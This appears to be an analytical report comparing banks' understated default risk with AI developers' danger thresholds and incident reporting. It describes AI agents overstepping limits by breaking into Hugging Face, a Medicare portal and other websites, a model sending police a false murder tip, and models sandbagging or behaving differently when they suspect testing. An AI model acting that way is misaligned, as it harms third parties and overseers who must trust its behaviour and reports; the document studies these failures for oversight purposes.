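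Banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. The risk-weight formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in their PD greatly reduces the capital required. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%, nearly nine times as high. Some of this gap would appear even with unbiased estimates, because loans whose risk a bank happened to underestimate tend to fall in the lowest group. But random error should also make the highest estimates too high, and in the group with the highest PDs, actual defaults were still 1.2 times the prediction. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans in the lowest group by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

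The banks may have known that the loans were risky. Interest averaged 8.8% on loans whose PDs determined capital requirements and 7.9% on the others, so banks charged more for the loans they had reported as safer. The researchers had to infer these rates from other data and could do so for only 11,759 loan records, but the difference remained when they compared loans to the same company in the same period.

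Estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system, so banks do not seem to have simply rewritten old estimates. The underestimation was worse for loans made in the year after the reform. In 2009, PDs for these loans fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made the year before. Staff may have left unfavourable judgements out of the models when assessing new borrowers. Another possible explanation is a winner's curse, in which each bank attracts the borrowers that its model happens to rate too favourably. That would require no deceit, but a bank misled by its own model should have charged those borrowers less interest, not more.

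Supervisors had approved these models but could still miss the errors, because they assessed hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest on individual loans. An annual check on a portfolio of 200 loans like those in the safest group could easily miss a ninefold understatement of the default rate. If the bank's estimates were right, it would expect about one default in eight years. At the actual rate it would expect about one a year, but there would still be a 35% chance of none in any given year.

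### A floor under modelled capital

The Basel Committee agreed in 2017 to limit how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Under the output floor, a bank's requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount given by a standard formula. If the standard formula requires €100 million and the bank's models produce €60 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. The same reforms raised the minimum probability of default that banks may use in their models for some loans.

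The floor doesn't depend on observed losses, so it can protect against errors that backtesting would take years to find. It also removes the reward for understating risk beyond a certain point, but it still allows smaller understatements. A bank whose true requirement is €90 million could report €75 million without reaching the floor. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49% for loans with modelled capital and 62% for loans still under the standard formula, a ratio of about 80%. A 72.5% floor would not have applied at that ratio, even though the estimated default probabilities were about a third too low. The comparison is rough, since the loans differed and the Committee has since revised the standard formula.

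A bank can also reach the floor because its assets really are safer than the standard formula assumes. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, cites Basel Committee figures that put the share of banks constrained by the floor at 6% at the end of 2021 and almost a quarter by 2028. These figures do not show how many of those banks understate their risk.

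Countries are adopting the floor at different speeds. The UK published its final rules in January 2026 and plans to start most of them in January 2027 (Eurofi, *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3*, 2026). The floor will reach its full level there in 2030 (Eurofi, *Divergent global implementation of Basel III*, 2025). Some in the European Union want to relax the floor, but the think tank CEPS (2026) argues there is no evidence that capital requirements have constrained banks' lending capacity in the euro area.

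US regulators pushed hard for the floor in international negotiations but left it out of their own proposal in March 2026, Risk.net reported in *US blows the floors off Basel III*. CEPS argues that this is no precedent for dropping the floor in Europe, because the US proposal also removes most internal models for credit risk. American banks would still use their own models mainly for trading risk, where supervisors can check the estimates against daily results.

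## AI developers judging whether their models cross a danger threshold

Bank supervisors can compare a risk estimate with 250 days of trading results, but AI developers have to estimate the danger of events that have rarely or never happened, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. Nobody can backtest most of these judgements, so developers' safety policies rely instead on tests of what a model can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

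### From a test result to a safeguard

Under a typical policy, staff test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They then judge whether the results meet a capability threshold that the policy describes in words. If the results meet it, the company must strengthen its safeguards before it releases the model, and under some policies before it develops the model further. Common safeguards include classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), limits on who can use the model, and protection against theft.

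A capability threshold is a proxy for a level of expected harm, which most developers never state. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical, by what the model can do. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold mentions "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no number. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

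In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for this capability, so even a perfectly accurate estimate would not have required a response.

### A common threshold based on expected harm

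Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that all developers share a set of minimum thresholds, which any company could make stricter. For deliberate misuse, they start from expected harm and work back to the test result that should trigger safeguards. They follow six steps from an earlier method for modelling AI risk, and the steps work much better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

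| Step | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define scenarios | Five types of attacker, from petty criminals to states | Attackers from novices to state programmes |
| 2. Build a risk model | Attempts × chance of success × harm per success | The same, with harm in casualties |
| 3. Estimate harm without AI | About $500 billion a year | Almost no modern attacks to learn from |
| 4. Choose a test that tracks the risk | The 32-step simulated attack | No suitable test covers the whole process |
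| 5. Estimate what AI adds | More attempts and a higher success rate | Uneven and uncertain |
| 6. Add up the scenarios | About $68 billion a year if anyone can use the model | No figure |

The calculation also allows for how the developer releases the model. If public access adds $67.9 billion of expected harm a year, a more restricted release that exposes the world to a fraction s of that danger adds s × $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the damage that counts as a catastrophe under a California law. Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep expected harm below that amount.

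These inputs are presented as illustrative, and uncertainty about current cybercrime damage alone puts the added harm anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Almost three-quarters of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI may also help defenders. The comparison with California law is also loose, because the law's $1 billion figure refers to a single incident. Still, the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range.

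A biased estimate could do the most damage when access is restricted. A developer that set s at 2% would get an estimate of $1.36 billion and exceed the limit, while one that set it at 1% would get $0.68 billion and stay under it. Outsiders could not easily tell which value of s was right without data on how often banned users get through the company's checks.

Partly for this reason, the proposed trigger for cyberattacks does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed the full simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget. For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposed trigger is three months of progress at least five times faster than the trend. Anterola and colleagues set no trigger for biological weapons. They explain that the number of attacks, the chance of success and the death toll are all hypothetical, so experts can refine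 their guesses but cannot check them against outcomes.

### Why honest tests can read low

Tests measure the capabilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation, and a determined user may draw out more. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's capabilities. But the number of attempts can greatly affect the result. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

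Test results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Anterola and colleagues report that models performed up to 59% better on the simulated network attack when they could process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million. Performance showed no sign of levelling off, so a well-funded attacker might do better than any of the testers.

Small samples add to the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at the full attack, and Anterola and colleagues put its chance of success below 5%. Ten failures alone are too few to support that estimate, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row 11% of the time. The 95% upper limit after ten failures is about 26%. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in one evaluation and six of ten in a later one, a difference that could be due to chance or to better testing.

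A model might also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such test awareness may be more common than the company believes. This awareness could distort alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it obeys a safety rule that conflicts with its task.

The effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested depends partly on how often it has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If it were equally suspicious in both settings, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real work. But a hypothetical model that suspected a test in 95% of tests and only 5% of real tasks could behave well in nearly every test and badly in most real work.

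A model may also deliberately underperform on tests of its ability. Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in trials of biological expertise, though the trials were small and the difference could also be due to chance.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because a written test is weak evidence of whether someone could do the laboratory work. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

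### Treating a threshold as crossed unless it can be ruled out

When the evidence is ambiguous, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer could wait for proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or it could apply a rule-out standard and treat the threshold as crossed unless it can show that the model is below it.

The case for requiring developers to rule out danger rests on comparing the harm from missing safeguards with the burden of unnecessary ones. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss if a model over the threshold has none. If the safeguards prevent that loss, they are worthwhile when p × L exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L. If L is 20 times C, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever p exceeds 5%. A developer that first required 95% confidence that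 the model was over the threshold would not apply them at p = 50%, and would accept an expected loss ten times their cost.

Anthropic adopted a version of this standard in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff had to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. In May 2025, they could not make that case for Claude Opus 4 on biological weapons. In a trial, people using the model had scored 1.82 times as high on their written protocols as those without it. Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards without establishing that the model was over the threshold. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High for biology that year, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence".

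The developer still decides what counts as ruling out a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, roughly the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy did not require one, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

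### Anthropic's change from thresholds to Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separated the safeguards Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its competitors do, such as ASL-3, from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. It also replaced the two thresholds for automated AI research with a single threshold close to the higher one.

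The main new element is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Under that version, Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft the report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

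No level of risk in the report automatically stops a release, but Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not matched them.

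Anthropic's policy still contains a harm threshold that works like the plant manager's $10 million limit. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic needs that argument only if it first determines that the industry's overall risk is high. If its experts underestimate that risk, the chief executive can approve the report without the board.

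The August report shows how hard it would be to check such an estimate. It makes eight main claims about the risk that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own, and it expresses their likelihood in words. For example, it calls hidden and severe misalignment across all situations "very unlikely", and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Reading these phrases as 1% and 60% gives a 0.4% chance of catastrophe from that source, while reading them as 5% and 55% gives 2.25%, more than five times as much. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is unusual because Claude is the subject.

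Anthropic can also change the thresholds. In April 2026 it acknowledged that many models already met a literal reading of its upper threshold, "significant help" towards new biological weapons, but said this reading did not match the risks it was concerned about. In May it rewrote the threshold so that a model crosses it only if it can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is broader in at least one respect, because it covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, while the old wording covered only far worse ones.

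In July, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research. If progress would have fallen to half its previous speed without AI tools, but the tools restored it to the old speed, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this as crossing this part of the threshold, which it says is meant to detect runaway acceleration. That aim is sensible, and Anthropic published both changes. But a company that can change its own threshold has less need to understate its estimates to stay below it.

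#### Karnofsky's defence and the objections

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old policy encouraged low estimates. If staff had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because a worrying conclusion no longer has such drastic consequences.

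He also doubts that a pause by one company would reduce the danger. A developer may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. If it paused during that period, he thinks, others would dismiss its warning and less careful competitors would catch up. In his experience, thresholds improved safety when the safeguards they required were difficult but achievable. ASL-3 led many teams to make the models harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. The safeguards for higher levels looked impossible to build in time, so they led to little useful work.

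Williams and Freund accept much of this, and became more positive about the new policy after reacting negatively at first. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report admitting high risk would attract less attention than a broken promise, and other companies might weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. They also object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

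Karnofsky's argument about incentives is persuasive, and evidence from banks supports it, since they gave lower estimates when a high one would have required them to hold more capital. But his solution makes estimates more honest partly by reducing their consequences. A high estimate that could previously have stopped a release would now mainly require an explanation.

Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even under the old commitment. The voluntary pause is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't need a binding rule to act, but the company can end it whenever it likes.

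### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI followed a rule-out standard in August 2026 for Astra, a model still in development. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, staff concluded that they could no longer rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

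Before it had confirmation, the company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

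Both the threshold and a recent security incident contributed to the slowdown. Other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterward, and might have done so even if Astra had been less capable.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating from the company. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so testers built a new set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Chrome. Astra did far better on this set than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected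 browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating because its examples involve one browser and one operating system, while the first definition of Critical requires success against "many" critical systems. A company determined to stay below the threshold could have asked for more evidence, but OpenAI treated these results as sufficient.

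In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, only 25 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a broadly available version was coming soon. Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous, the release decision depended on an estimate of the safeguards, which OpenAI also made itself.

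The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but limited. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past its refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, so the overall risk should be lower.

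OpenAI also gave its models very hard tasks along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. The previous model attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra would behave the same way outside a test, but a model that recognised the test and held back would produce the same result.

### Whether developers' estimates run low

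Commercial pressure and vague thresholds both favour low estimates of harm, but the cases of Claude Opus 4 and Astra show that developers do sometimes escalate on their own findings. In both cases, the company acted before it was sure that its model had crossed the threshold.

Announced crossings show that AI developers sometimes judge their own models to be over a danger threshold, but they are much weaker evidence of how often developers are wrong when they judge a model to be below it. An announced crossing is public, while a mistaken decision that a model is below the threshold looks the same as a correct one. A high rating also has some commercial value because it advertises the model's capabilities.

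Both escalations were also manageable for the developers. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and the Critical rating delayed Astra without preventing its release. The pressure should be greatest where crossing a threshold would mean a long pause, a situation developers have not yet faced. Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the levels where it expected such a pause. German banks understated default risk most where doing so saved the most capital, and AI developers might follow the same pattern. Anthropic's case differs, however, because it openly changed its rules rather than reporting wrong figures.

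In Anthropic's biology trials, Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.97, close enough to the company's preset limit of 2 to raise suspicion. A single result just under a limit does not prove bias, especially in a small trial. A cluster of such results would be stronger evidence, as it was in Colombian procurement, but developers have published too few results for anyone to look for one.

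Anthropic has corrected some of its own judgements. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the August Risk Report raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. These corrections suggest that the earlier assessments were too favourable, though newer models may also have increased the risk. Anthropic published both corrections itself, which shows the value of the policy's requirement to review past reports.

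Developers could check their judgements about ability more systematically by retesting old models, without waiting for a biological attack to show whether a model was dangerous. A company could record the probability it gives to each model being over a threshold, then retest the model a year later with better elicitation and a larger computing budget. If many of the models it had put at 5% turned out to be over the threshold, its estimates would have been too low.

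## AI companies reporting their own incidents

AI developers can retest an old model to check whether they judged its abilities correctly, but to find out how much harm those abilities cause, they need incident reports. A company can use these reports to correct its next estimate, and a regulator can use them to check the company. But the company that caused the harm usually writes the report, just as the military that carried out an air strike usually counts the casualties.

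An AI company's record of its own incidents may omit an incident, or the worst part of one. It may be complete but arrive too late for the people affected to protect themselves. The company and those people may also agree on the facts but disagree about how serious an incident is.

### The Cruise crash

The best-documented omission comes from Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and braked to a stop. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

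The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required a report within a day whenever a driverless car hit a pedestrian, and an update after ten days. Cruise therefore did not have to judge whether the crash was serious enough to report. It filed both reports, but neither mentioned that the car had moved again and dragged the woman.

Staff also met NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials on 3 October. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise. The report found that staff tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody described the dragging aloud. Journalists received a clip that ended before the dragging.

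The DMV says Cruise showed it only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. The DMV heard about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the complete video and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a deal with federal prosecutors. In that deal, it admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence the investigation, although Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that staff meant to mislead officials in the meetings. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the penalties. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors stopped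 funding the robotaxi business a year later, citing its cost and growing competition.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia is mainly a case of delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data.

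OpenAI discovered the breach only later, in a review of billions of past agent runs that it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. By then OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 days.

The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days, so the government contributed to the delay too.

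*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early notice might have contained mistakes, but Services Australia could not fix the weakness in its server until it knew about it, and OpenAI could have sent a full account of the agent's behaviour later.

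The two sides disagreed less about the harm. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted that there were no "broader compromises" but called the incident "obviously unacceptable". He also said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

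Severity mattered more for the failed attempt on the health institute. OpenAI decided that this incident did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". But researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI oversight, found traces of attempted hacking in public logs. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the attempts to 20–21 June and reports no sign that any succeeded.

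Both accounts could be right if OpenAI rated only what its agents obtained, not what they tried to obtain. That would be a sensible way to decide whether the institute needed an urgent warning, but a poor way to learn from incidents, because an agent that fails to break into one health agency may succeed at the next, as this one did.

### The false murder tip

Anthropic took almost as long to report a smaller incident. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude sent a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that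 it had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

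Anthropic described the case two days later, alongside others in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a fee for data. The company judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

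That is a fair description of how the murder tip turned out, but the outcome was good partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. If the filter had a 10% chance of missing such a tip, and a detective would then have spent 20 hours on it, the expected loss was two hours of police time, even though the actual loss was close to zero. If a thousand agents did the same thing, police could expect to lose about 2,000 hours. Decisions about how to supervise the next agent should therefore be based on expected harm, although actual harm is the right measure of what Anthropic owes the police.

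| | Cruise crash | Medicare portal | Murder tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered it | Cruise, within hours | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic, in a later review |
| First notice to the authorities | 1 day, without the dragging | 83 days | 81 days |
| Company's account of the harm | Left out the dragging | No evidence of access to personal data | Minimal impact |
| Response of those affected | Regulators suspended permits and imposed penalties | "Obviously unacceptable" | Delay "unacceptable" |
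| Main problem | Omission | Delay | Delay and disputed severity |

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot match Anthropic's cases with their own records. Anthropic made checking easier in one of the earlier hacking cases by publishing a transcript of the model's actions for others to analyse.

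### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI has also confirmed incidents only after other people revealed them. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of its agents took over a German wiki site and that the company confirmed this only after a Reuters story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. In the Hugging Face case, the main problem was that OpenAI did not know about the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been told. OpenAI confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

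A legal deadline might have forced OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, but it would not have helped with an attack that OpenAI had not noticed. Detecting such an attack requires better monitoring. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Medicare breach and alerted staff at once.

Outside searches suggest that the activity was wider than OpenAI's early disclosures implied. Cable and colleagues found strong evidence of agents bypassing web restrictions from 6 March, about two months before the earliest incident then known, and weaker evidence from November 2025. They linked some of the later activity to OpenAI. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the forensics company Asymmetric Security listed 55 websites that OpenAI's agents had targeted between March and September.

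Most of the data was public, so these lists should not be read as 55 break-ins. A second investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), found two failed hacking attempts and many cases of aggressive but less serious probing. It found no access to non-public information, but the logs are incomplete and successful attacks could be missing from them.

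OpenAI began publishing incidents under a voluntary framework in September, starting with six cases. It added four in October and rated two of them "critical". It had taken months to discover or disclose those two, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The "critical" ratings are some evidence that OpenAI does not always minimise its own incidents.

### What the law requires

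Three sets of rules now cover incidents involving the most powerful AI models, though New York's takes effect only on 1 January 2027. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

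- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from human control;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorised access or changes to them, resulting in death or bodily injury;
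- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to use largely the same definitions, but with a shorter deadline.

The European Union's AI Act covers much smaller harms. Its definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice gives signatories two days to report infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other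 harms.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | 2–15 days after learning of the model's involvement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

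The American penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is a small sum. Cruise paid twice that over one crash. The European maximum is far higher, at €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

Neither the Medicare breach nor the murder tip appears to meet California's definition. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents were not deceiving their developers. Even if the agent had copied the medical records of every Australian, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under SB 53. Other laws, such as data breach laws, could still have applied.

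Setting the threshold so high is reasonable, because California wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophes and a small state office could be overwhelmed by reports of minor errors, such as an agent filling in the wrong form. But smaller incidents and near misses provide far more data for checking a company's estimates, and in the United States companies largely decide for themselves whether to publish that data.

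The Medicare breach comes closer to the European definition, because the code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. A five-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach was not serious, or that European rules do not cover an unreleased model attacking a server in Australia.

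### Who decides that a report is due

Under all three sets of rules, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. Some parts of the definitions, such as whether somebody died, leave little room for argument, but others depend heavily on judgement. To report a deceptive model in California, a developer has to conclude that the model deceived it, that this happened outside a test designed to provoke deception, and that the behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. A company could accept the first two points and still avoid reporting by rejecting the third, which is the kind of risk estimate that tends to be too low.

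The developer also influences when the reporting period starts. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the New York law described the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred. A company that notices something strange on day 1 and confirms it on day 30 could then report on day 33 and be on time. The European code is stricter because reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Its signatories also agree to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. California requires large developers to explain how they identify critical incidents, but sets no minimum effort for identifying them.

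The federal rule that applied to Cruise had a much simpler trigger. It required a report because a driverless car had hit a pedestrian. An equivalent rule for AI agents could require a report whenever an agent ran commands on an outside server without permission, whatever the developer thought of the damage. This rule would cover some harmless cases, and developers might dispute what counts as permission, but it would still have covered the Medicare breach regardless of how serious OpenAI considered it.

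A regulator can challenge a developer's judgement only after learning about the event. California also lets members of the public report incidents, which could bring in findings like Transluce's. But companies' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and California will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, starting in 2027. Researchers won't be able to compare individual reports with their own records, as they could with the Pentagon's list of accepted strikes in Yemen.

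### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people outside a company's management who know about an incident, as in the weeks before Reuters reported on the German wiki. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

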